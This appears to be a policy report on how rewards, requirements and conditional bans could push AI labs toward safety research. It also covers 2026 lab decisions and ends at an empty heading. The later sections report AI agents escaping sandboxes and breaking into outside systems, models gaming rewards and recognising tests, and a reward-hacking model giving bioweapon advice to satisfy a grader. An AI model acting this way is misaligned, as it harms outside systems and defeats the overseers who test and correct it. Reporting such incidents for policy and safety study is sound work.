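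In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines regulator, told manufacturers to review their existing data and propose new instructions for use in children if the data were good enough. *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations* reports that only a few well-designed studies followed. A company could comply without running any studies, much as an AI lab can satisfy a disclosure law by describing tests it already does.

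A 1997 US law offered drug companies a reward for studying their drugs in children. If the FDA requests a study and the company completes it, the company gets six more months before cheaper copies of the drug can compete with it, even if the study shows that the drug doesn't work in children.

The reward depends on how well a drug sells rather than on how much children need the research. A drug with sales of $1 billion a year earns $500 million in six months. If cheap copies would have taken 55% of that, the reward is worth $275 million in extra revenue, which easily covers a $40 million study. For a drug with sales of $50 million a year, the reward is worth less than $14 million, and the company would lose money by doing the same study.

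Drug companies had done little research on children before the late 1990s, but by May 2008 they had run more than 300 studies under the scheme, leading to 148 changes to drug labels, according to *Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA*. About half of the studies tested whether a drug worked. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, but companies had to complete studies requested by the FDA to earn the reward, so many of the studies probably wouldn't have happened otherwise.

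The public paid a high price for this research, because patients and insurers had to wait longer for cheaper drugs. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* (Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues, 2024) estimated costs and revenues for four cancer drugs. On average, the studies cost the companies $39 million per drug, and the extra six months brought in $309 million. A government that had paid for the studies directly would have spent about an eighth as much. Only one of the four drugs gained approval for use in children, though a study that finds a drug doesn't help them is useful too.

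Those four drugs may not be typical, but a larger study by Sinha and colleagues had similar results. It covered 141 trials and found a median cost of $36.4 million per drug and a median net return of $176 million, according to *The Use of Off-Label Medications in Newborn Infants*. Some companies did lose money. *Pharmaceutical research in paediatric populations and the new EU Paediatric Legislation* cites a 2007 finding by Li and colleagues that the scheme overpaid the makers of best-selling drugs, while the makers of other drugs could lose money.

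### When the law required the studies

The FDA also tried to require studies in children, but opponents successfully challenged its rule in court, according to *Drugs for neglected tropical diseases*. Congress then gave the agency that power in the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003. *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations* reports that between September 2007 and June 2010, 151 studies came from the requirement alone, 51 from the reward alone and 71 from both. The requirement therefore contributed to about four-fifths of the studies, and it reached drugs for which the reward was too small to matter.

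Many of the required studies arrive late. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) covers every new drug that the agency approved from 2011 to 2023 with a pediatric study requirement, except those later withdrawn from sale. Of the 222 studies due by the end of 2024, companies finished 24% by the original deadline and 55% in all.

| | Reward | Requirement |
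|---|---|---|
| Studies, September 2007 to June 2010 | 51, plus 71 under both | 151, plus 71 under both |
| Who pays | Patients and insurers, through higher prices | The company, unless it also earns the reward |
| Changes to labels | 148 changes from over 300 studies, 1998 to 2008 | 64 of the 117 drugs with studies due by the end of 2024 |
| What happens if the company does nothing | It gets no reward | It may face action, but the FDA has few powers once a drug is on sale |

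The two sets of label figures are not directly comparable, because the reward figures cover studies that companies chose to do, while the requirement figures include drugs whose studies were never done.

The law was originally meant to make companies produce the results before a drug went on sale. But *Policy strategies for inclusion of pregnant and lactating women in vaccine research* explains that companies can ask to postpone the study until after approval, and the FDA often agrees. The company can then sell the drug to adults whether or not it finishes the study. By 2023 the FDA had granted more than 700 extensions.

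Companies were more likely to finish easier studies. They completed 71% of those that measured how a child's body handles a drug, but only 47% of those that tested whether the drug worked. Unfavorable results also took longer to reach doctors. When a study supported using a drug in children, the label changed an average of 5.7 years after approval, compared with 8.3 years when the study found a lack of safety or benefit.

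Some of the delays may be justified. It can be hard to find enough children with a rare disease, and the public records McGonigle and colleagues used aren't detailed enough to tell good reasons for delay from bad ones. Still, a requirement that gets about half the studies done is a big improvement on the 1994 rule, which produced very few.

### A limit that nobody could yet meet

The United States has also required pollution cuts that no company yet knew how to make in a mass-produced car. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel in the exhaust of new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. The law left companies to decide how much to spend on research, but set a fine of up to $10,000 for each car that broke the limits. A company that sold a million such cars could have owed $10 billion.

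Car makers and their suppliers made the catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust gases before they leave the car, durable enough for ordinary use. Most new American cars had one by 1975. The law seems very likely to have caused this, because a converter made a car more expensive and did almost nothing for its driver. Every company had to meet the same limits, so none lost customers to a dirtier rival by complying.

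However, companies said they couldn't meet the deadlines, and after a court case the EPA and then Congress granted delays. The original limits on carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel did not take full effect until the early 1980s. A government that demands an unproven technology may have to choose between shutting down an industry and backing down, and companies know it is more likely to back down.

### Does frontier AI meet the same conditions?

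These measures worked best when the government could check whether it had got what it wanted. An instrument can measure a car's exhaust, and the FDA can see whether a company has handed in a study. Nobody can measure how likely an AI model is to cause a disaster, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. But governments can check some narrower safety goals. Testers can time how long they take to get past a bioweapons filter, and anyone can check whether a lab has run a human uplift trial on its model. A government could ask for such a trial much as the FDA asks drug companies for studies in children.

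Publishing information also works only if someone can act on it. A diner who sees a B in a restaurant's window can eat elsewhere. People can't easily avoid pollution, but Sanders found that households still changed their beliefs about local pollution after the inventory expanded, although earlier researchers had found no effect on what households did. AI only partly meets this condition, because a lab's staff and business customers can put pressure on the lab, but most of the people a disaster would harm can't. Rewards and requirements depend less on other people acting on the information, because the regulator decides whether the company has done the work.

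AI companies' safety work mostly lacks independent checking. Los Angeles inspectors visited restaurants at random times, and the FDA counts a required study as "fulfilled" only after reviewing the company's report. But AI labs still produce most of the public figures about their own safety work. METR got deep access to Anthropic but could not publish most of its best evidence. The auditors promised under the White House accord, and those that Illinois will require from 2028, could improve this if they have the skill and authority to judge the quality of research, so that a lab can't satisfy them with a long report on an easy question.

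No AI law yet ties a reward or penalty to completed safety research. This is the easiest of the conditions for a government to meet, because it requires legislation rather than a scientific advance. The closest thing so far is the labs' own promise not to release a dangerous model until its safeguards are ready.

The timing of the reward or penalty would matter even more for AI than for medicines. Drug companies planned for each required study in children to take 5.6 years on average, and a medicine can stay on sale for decades. A lab may replace its best model within months. If it could release a model first and finish the research later, the model might be obsolete before the study was due. A government would have to require short studies before release, or longer ones on methods that would also work on later models. But requiring a study before release can delay a useful product. The FDA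 postpones studies in children partly so that adults don't have to wait for a useful drug.

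## Can a government pay for safety research or require it?

A government can pay for safety research, order labs to spend a set share of their money on it, or forbid them to train or release a model until they can show that it is safe enough. Britain and its partners already pay for some research, mostly outside the labs. The other two measures are still proposals. The conditional ban seems the most likely to get labs to do more research, because they would need the research to release a new model. It would only work if labs couldn't meet the standard with paperwork alone.

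### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In its first round, the fund gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

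Researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science could apply. Besides money, the fund offers cloud computing, advice from UK AISI's alignment team and private investment for ideas that could become products. The computing matters most to university researchers, who can rarely afford to run experiments on large models.

The backers include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, several philanthropic funders, and four big technology companies. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business supported the fund from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. The launch announcement gives a figure only for Amazon, which offered up to £5 million in computing credits. The fund's website lists all four companies but not their contributions, so it doesn't show how much company money the public money attracted.

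The companies' contributions add to safety research only if the money would not have funded it anyway. A lab that gives £5 million from its advertising budget adds £5 million of research, but if it takes the money from its own alignment team, the total stays the same, although the work moves to people who are freer to publish it. Amazon's credits are also hard to value, because spare computing time costs the company much less than the list price and researchers who learn to use its systems may become customers.

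The fund could also save labs money, if they cut their own research because the public was paying for similar work. This seems a minor worry at the fund's present size. The first round was worth roughly $36 million, less than a fifth of what the hypothetical $10 billion lab spends on alignment each year, so no large lab could replace its own programme with it.

The case for the fund is stronger for research outside the labs, because it can pay for general methods that labs neglect when rivals would benefit too. But a grant to a university doesn't make a lab do more research. The AI Security Institute also thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, which is a problem for a field where training a new researcher takes several years.

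### Tax credits and matched funding

A government could instead subsidise the labs' own research through the tax system. Many countries already give tax credits for research and development in general. Economists mostly find that companies respond by reporting more research, though some of the increase can be ordinary spending relabelled as research.

With a 20% credit for alignment research, the invented lab might raise its spending from $200 million to $230 million. The government would pay $46 million and get $30 million of additional research, because most of the credit would go to work the lab was doing anyway. If the credit covered only the increase over the previous year, it would cost $6 million. But a lab whose whole budget was growing by 50% a year would probably have raised its alignment spending to $300 million without any credit, and it would still collect $20 million.

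The definition of safety matters even more here than in a public report, because the lab gets money for each dollar it can reclassify as safety spending. If monitoring and dual-purpose training counted, the hypothetical lab could claim the credit on $2.5 billion and receive $500 million without starting any new projects.

A tax credit also does little about the shortage of computing for safety research. If an hour on a chip costs a lab $3 and a customer would pay $8 for it, the lab gives up $8 of revenue by using the hour for research. A 20% credit returns 60 cents of that cost. Matched funding, in which the government adds a dollar for every new dollar the lab spends, would return $3, leaving the lab $5 short of the revenue it gave up.

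A contract for a specific study would avoid some of this waste. The government could pay a lab to run a human uplift trial and hand over the results, much as the FDA requests particular studies in children. It should pay close to what the trial costs, unlike the American drug scheme, which overpaid.

### A third of the budget

In October 2023 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with 22 other experts, proposed that companies and governments spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published a revised version of their paper in May 2024. They reasoned that safety funding should be comparable to capabilities funding, VentureBeat reported at the time. Nobody knew how to reliably align AI with complex values, and companies in a race might neglect expensive testing and oversight. The paper listed problems that needed research breakthroughs,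 such as understanding a model's inner workings and overseeing systems that produce false but convincing answers.

A third of the invented lab's $10 billion is about $3.3 billion. If the rule applied only to the $6 billion left after the cost of serving customers, the lab would have to spend $2 billion. The table shows how much it would have to increase its spending in each case.

| What counts as safety | Spending now | To reach $3.3bn | To reach $2bn |
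|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | $0.2bn | Nearly 17 times as much | 10 times as much |
| Alignment research and testing | $0.3bn | 11 times as much | Nearly 7 times as much |
| The above and monitoring | $1.8bn | 85% more | 11% more |
| The above and training that serves both ends | $2.5bn | A third more | Already complies |

The same rule could therefore change the lab's work a great deal or not at all, depending on what counts toward the share. "Ethical use" widens the definition further, because it could cover work on privacy or bias that has little to do with the dangers described here. A small share with a narrow definition would do more than a large share with a broad one. If the law required the lab to spend 5% of its whole budget on alignment research and testing alone, the lab would have to find another $200 million, whereas a 25% share that counted everything would require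 no extra spending.

A share of research computing would be easier to audit than a share of money. A one-third requirement would be more than five times the 6% that Anthropic reported. But even a well-audited share measures only the resources that go into research. A lab that had to use up its quota by December could rerun old tests on thousands of chips and learn very little.

### Research as the way to proceed

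Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors also wanted governments to be ready to pause development in response to worrying capabilities until adequate protections existed. Under such a rule, a lab would need those protections before developing its next model, but it would decide how much to spend on them.

Suppose the invented lab has a model that would earn $300 million a month, and a law forbids its release until the lab's monitor catches 95% of sabotage attempts in a test the lab hasn't seen. The monitor now catches 80%, and small repairs would take ten months to close the gap. A $200 million research programme would close it in three. Releasing the model seven months sooner would earn the lab $2.1 billion, so it would have a financial reason to fund the research as well as a safety one.

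Whether this works depends on how high the standard is set. A lab whose monitor already caught 96% would pass the test and release the model without doing any new research. If nobody knew how to reach 95%, the lab might spend its money on lobbying for a lower number instead, and a government can give way, as happened with car makers in the 1970s.

Delay already has some of this effect without a law. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller experiments to gather "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI set this condition itself and could have dropped it at any time.

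### Amodei's two proposals

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei proposes treating frontier models like aircraft, which need a regulator's approval before they carry passengers. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation in a regulatory market like the one described earlier.

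By November, Amodei (2026) had gone further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a link between capability and safety. The largest change is that the rules would apply before release. A company would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block either step, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A lab also couldn't train or deploy a model past set capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security.

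This last principle is the most likely to produce research because it calls for an improvement. Under the June plan, a model passes unless an outside test finds an unacceptable risk. That gives the lab good reason to improve its safeguards but little reason to invent a better test, which might find a risk that would stop the model from passing. If the lab had to show that the model is safe, it would have a reason to develop a good test.

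The speed limit could also help safety research. It would bar a new model with much greater capabilities from working on improving its successors for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which the model can do security and safety research once the company has cleared it for internal use. If a law had the same exemption and a lab finished such a model every 120 days, the lab's safety researchers could have the best AI tools to themselves for up to three-quarters of the time.

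### OpenAI's safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring labs to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documents would be safety cases, which other safety-critical industries have long used (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

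Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines also tell developers to track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and to set a rate that blocks further training. If the limit were 10% and a model recognised 40% of its tests, the lab would have to develop more realistic tests before it could continue training, which is research that a compliance document rarely leads to.

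The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. By 18 November, however, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at every stage from research to public release, and said the new requirements were slowing the company's releases. The main weakness is that OpenAI's managers and committees decide whether the evidence is good enough. They can accept weak evidence when a rival is about to launch something, and outsiders might not know. A law could keep the safety case and give an outsider one of the vetoes.

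### Pachocki's shared limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed the most direct link between capability and research. He wants developers to agree on capability limits that none of them will cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), his example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. A lab couldn't meet that condition by relabelling its existing work, because the successor doesn't exist yet.

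The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better). Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that better prediction is the main source of unexpected new abilities. On OpenAI's test data, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems, and OpenAI expects further large changes between 0.70 and 0.68.

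If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the model at 0.99 gave the correct next piece of text a typical probability of 37%. That probability is 47% at 0.76 and would be 51% at 0.68. Part of the difficulty is that a limit would have to separate safe from unsafe within a few percentage points.

Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses in the plan. Labs use different test data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Training a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a lab could stay within the limit and still build something dangerous. He would use other measurements alongside perplexity, but he did not give a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to the plan.

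On 30 November, the day Amodei published his five principles, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* backed the general idea that labs should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold.

| Proposal | What it could stop | What would let the lab proceed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June 2026 | Release | Outside tests find no unacceptable risk | Government |
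| Amodei, November 2026 | Training, internal use and release | The same, plus safety gains that match the model's capability | Government |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Further reinforcement learning | A documented argument, with evidence, that the run is safe | The company's senior managers |
| Pachocki's limits | Passing a shared level of capability | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI | Not yet settled |

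A threshold could also require a lab to shift resources instead of stopping. A lab that passed it might have to raise safety's share of research computing from 6% to 30%, and could then continue training more slowly. No one would have to decide whether the evidence was good enough, which avoids a standoff over a standard nobody can meet. But this brings back the problem of deciding what counts as safety. The computing logs that Dean and Larsen proposed would help, because an increase of 24 percentage points would be detectable even with an error of 6.

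### Gaming the evidence

The obvious objection to tax credits and required shares is that companies can relabel other work as safety research. Relabelling is much less useful for meeting a required test result, because calling a project "safety" doesn't make a monitor catch more sabotage. But companies can game evidence too. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He also accuses Anthropic of already writing one safety framework for the law and keeping another for its real decisions.

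Independent audits and hidden tests would deal with part of this. Embedded evaluators could also see whether the people who wrote a safety case believed it.

A harder problem is that a law specifying the evidence may specify the wrong evidence. Amodei warns in his June essay that a rigid list of requirements could easily lead a company to put 95% of its compliance effort into things that matter very little, while the largest risks turn out not to be on the list. He says Anthropic has seen this happen with its own policies. If the standard is vague, companies can respond with the same empty wording they already use to comply with disclosure laws. The best compromise is probably for the law to name the danger and for an agency with technical staff to choose the tests and replace them when they become outdated.

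### Too few researchers

More money can't produce experienced alignment researchers in a year. If the invented lab had to raise its alignment spending from $200 million to $3.3 billion, it would hire people from universities, charities and UK AISI, and much of the apparent increase would be research that was already being done elsewhere. A government that sets a condition on progress also needs skilled people to judge the evidence. UK AISI has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so regulators and labs are already competing for the same few experts.

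Labs can also draw safety researchers from their own capabilities teams. Anthropic is moving more than 100 of its staff to safety work. These people need time to learn the field, but they know how large models work and already have access to them. A condition on progress encourages these moves, since a lab that can't train its next model has less work for its training team. A required share could rise slowly, by perhaps two percentage points a year, and count computing as well as salaries. Grants like the Alignment Project's help by bringing people into safety research from other fields.

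### Foreign rivals

President Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This is a serious objection to any rule that slows only American labs. Amodei estimates that American labs lead Chinese models by six to 12 months in most cases. If each 90-day wait delayed them by the full 90 days, two to four waits would use up that lead.

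The real loss should be smaller, because a lab could keep working with its older models during the wait. Amodei also wants to slow China by having the United States block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment, cut off remote access to data centres, and make it harder to copy American models by training on their answers. He accepts that a complete pause would be a mistake if it let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. His plan would give up some of the American lead for safety, and it depends on export controls that the government may not adopt or enforce.

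The objection is much weaker against grants, which slow nobody down. It is also weak against a required share of a few percent. If a 5% rule made the invented lab spend an extra $200 million on safety, all taken from capabilities work, the lab would be shifting 2% of its budget.

### Do the rules protect the biggest labs?

Anthropic and OpenAI are both asking for rules that they could meet more easily than most companies could. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, who argues that regulating labs with many lawyers lets those labs write the rules and shut others out. He also objects that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has no plan for controlling the officials who would have the power to stop a model. According to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception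 outside Anthropic.

Safety requirements can burden smaller companies more than larger ones. A safety case that costs $100 million would take 1% of a $10 billion budget but 20% of a $500 million one. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. If a law adopted that body's standards, those three companies would also be tested against rules they helped write.

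But some details of the November plan don't fit the charge. The rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would never have to prepare a safety case. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they have followed the rules. A company that only wanted protection would presumably ask for the opposite on both points. The race models also suggest that a lab might want a law for a more ordinary reason, because it would fall too far behind its rivals if it were careful alone.

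Other critics think the plan is so weak that it protects the labs. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A permanent ban might prevent more danger than any condition, but it would remove the labs' commercial reason to do the research, since no result would ever let them proceed.

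A government could reduce the advantage of large labs by keeping them off the panel that sets the tests and by paying for the methods that every company will need. If a public fund developed a good test for sabotage and published as much of it as was safe, a smaller competitor wouldn't have to spend $100 million developing its own. The large labs could still object to a test, but only in public and with evidence.

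## Why did labs move people and computing to safety work in 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted training and moved resources to safety and security, although no law required them to. Accidents during testing seem to be the main reason for their actions in August. But Anthropic had begun moving people in April, before those accidents, and it says its decision to delay its next model was unrelated to any incident. Much of the effort at both companies went into security and monitoring, so these changes probably added less research than the announcements suggest.

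### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that the agents discovered one another and coordinated. Altman said the episode caused the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy.

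OpenAI had a second scare on 7 August. Astra, an unreleased model, did so well in internal tests that the company couldn't rule out that it had reached the "critical" threshold for cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. Astra played no part in the break-in, according to *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had got into real computer systems because someone had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. On 4 August UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, in which testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

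### What OpenAI did

Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code in its research clusters or using tools that could reach the internet. It then checked each type of work before letting it resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It also reports that OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work as it moved work to more secure systems, so alignment researchers may have resumed their experiments sooner than other teams.

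OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools, for models at or above a set capability level. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference (running models, as opposed to training them) that it monitors.

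That is much less than 20% of the company's computing. Suppose a lab uses 1,000 chips for inference, and 300 of them do work that needs monitoring. The monitors would need another 60 chips, or 6% of the lab's inference computing and a smaller share of its total. This differs from the 20% that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team in 2023, because that computing was for research, while this is for operations.

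In an August interview quoted by thezvi, Altman said that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute", but he gave no amount. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reported a shift of resources towards safety.

OpenAI's own figures show that pausing one kind of work doesn't necessarily free much computing for safety. After the company restricted Astra-class models in August, the GPUs allocated to them fell by 59.2%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). Some of the work on those other models may have been safety research, but OpenAI may also have continued ordinary research using weaker models.

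In September OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that it did so to work on safety and security, although this hurt its competitive position. TechCrunch linked the suspension to further incidents, including one in which an agent accessed a public chatbot during a training task.

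### What Anthropic did

Anthropic made its first large move in early April, three months before the break-in. Its security team had decided that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the company's staff were using autonomous agents on a much larger scale.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also took some researchers off training to work on safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. The moves were temporary. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 engineers stayed from early April to mid-June, they did about 30 person-years of work.

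Also in April, Anthropic stopped changing its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks a model practises on during training, for about a month. The company had been creating them faster than it could check them, and some allowed reward hacking. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using and put them back only after fixing them. Two months earlier, it had thrown away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started to game its rewards.

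After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber testing of unreleased models. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to catch models that tried to escape. Constantin reported on 19 August that Anthropic saw no need to slow down, so the company apparently considered these pauses repairs.

By 30 November Anthropic had changed its mind. Amodei announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. They came mainly from the teams that train and run its models, according to Mathur. Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted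 computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

### How much of this was research?

This table counts security separately from other safety operations, because so many of the changes were meant to keep attackers out or models in.

| When | Company | Change | Main type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to early summer | Anthropic | About 150 engineers and some researchers moved | Security |
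| April | Anthropic | Month-long freeze on training environments | Operations |
| July and August | OpenAI | Limits on running code, then a two-week training pause | Security and operations |
| August | OpenAI | Monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing it covers | Operations |
| August | OpenAI | Largest run on hold during smaller experiments | Partly research |
| August | Anthropic | Pauses in cyber testing and risky training | Security and operations |
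| August | Anthropic | Studies of why models misbehaved | Research |
| September | OpenAI | Suspension of top models' training and testing | Security and operations |
| November to January | Anthropic | Six-week delay; over 100 more staff moved | Mixed |

Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown of the last row, so it could include a lot of research or very little. If 100 people were divided evenly among alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, 25 would work on alignment. Some of those working on monitoring might invent new methods, but others might install existing ones.

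The clearest research came from Anthropic's attempt to explain its own incidents. It suspected that its models had ignored evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. To test this, its researchers reran the models with small changes to the situation and looked inside the networks to see what the models had registered. Nobody could have asked exactly these questions before the incidents, so this seems to be additional research.

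In a second study, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. It then put the model in simulated versions of the summer's incidents, where another AI model made up the results of its actions. The cheating model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems. To satisfy a grader, it would also give advice on making bioweapons. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved much better.

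This study might have happened anyway, because Anthropic had worked on reward hacking since an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. But the incidents gave the researchers realistic cases to test, and Anthropic thanked OpenAI for publishing the details of one of them.

Nearly all the figures for 2026 come from the companies themselves. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November training date or will see when training begins. Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so there is good reason to believe it postponed something. But the prospectus doesn't show how much safety work the company did with the extra time.

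### Cuts and departures

OpenAI also made changes that could have weakened its safety work. At the end of July, just after the break-in, it disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Senior staff in separate teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI described the cuts as streamlining before its share listing. Its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, and its ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, left around the same time.

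Splitting up a team doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of safety work, and specialists may work better alongside the engineers whose models they test. But they may find it harder to object to a release without a manager of their own. Without staff numbers from before and after, we can't tell whether OpenAI ended the summer with more or fewer safety researchers.

In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT, and The Irish Times reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was taking resources from experimental work to do it. Part of the August shift may therefore have restored work that OpenAI had recently cut back.

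A company can slow its largest training runs while automation speeds up its other research. On 6 September OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google kept releasing frontier models. According to Freedom Bunker, it released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself, the danger Amodei gave as a reason to slow down.

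Releases are a poor guide to safety effort. Anthropic released two updated models on 9 November, after deciding to delay its next training run. A company can also speed up its main work while hiring safety researchers, so the contrast that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* drew in August may not reflect a difference in safety effort.

Google, Meta and xAI do not seem to have publicly described moving staff or computing to safety on the scale that OpenAI and Anthropic described. They may have moved people without announcing it. Companies that have just had an embarrassing accident also have more reason than others to publicise their response.

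### Did the accidents cause the shift?

The accidents explain the August changes well. OpenAI gave the break-in and the Astra result as its reasons, and the changes fit those reasons closely. It built stronger sandboxes because agents had escaped from one, and it extended its monitoring to cover runs with tool use that had previously gone unmonitored. A company that mainly wanted to impress regulators or investors could have chosen something less disruptive than stopping its own training.

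Even critics of OpenAI say it responds to accidents. David Robinson, who led its work on safety transparency before he left, argued in The Atlantic that the company fixes problems only once they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He objected to this because an accident with the most capable systems might leave no chance to fix anything.

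In August, Altman cited another reason, the "various degrees of misalignment" that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing. thezvi thinks this may have been the main reason. If so, the company was responding to its own test results as well as to public embarrassment. That would mean good tests can lead to more safety work without an accident, provided the company acts on what it finds.

Accidents can't explain what Anthropic did in April, when it cited the growing capability of its models and its heavier use of agents. Anthropic also doesn't accept accidents as the reason for its later delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". A company has an obvious interest in describing a delay as foresight, and Anthropic had already called its summer incidents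 a failure of operational security. But the delay began months after those incidents, so it clearly wasn't an emergency repair.

Accidents had the widest effect when companies described them publicly. Anthropic found its own three incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, and it strengthened its sandboxes partly because of how OpenAI's agents had escaped. A government can help labs learn from accidents by requiring them to share the details with each other. Under SB 53, companies report incidents only to the state.

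A UK AISI test also contributed. Anthropic said the incident in that test was one of the events that led to its August changes and to its study of why the models had misbehaved. This is the most direct link between a government body and new safety research at a lab in 2026, although it came from a test that went wrong.

### Did employees cause it?

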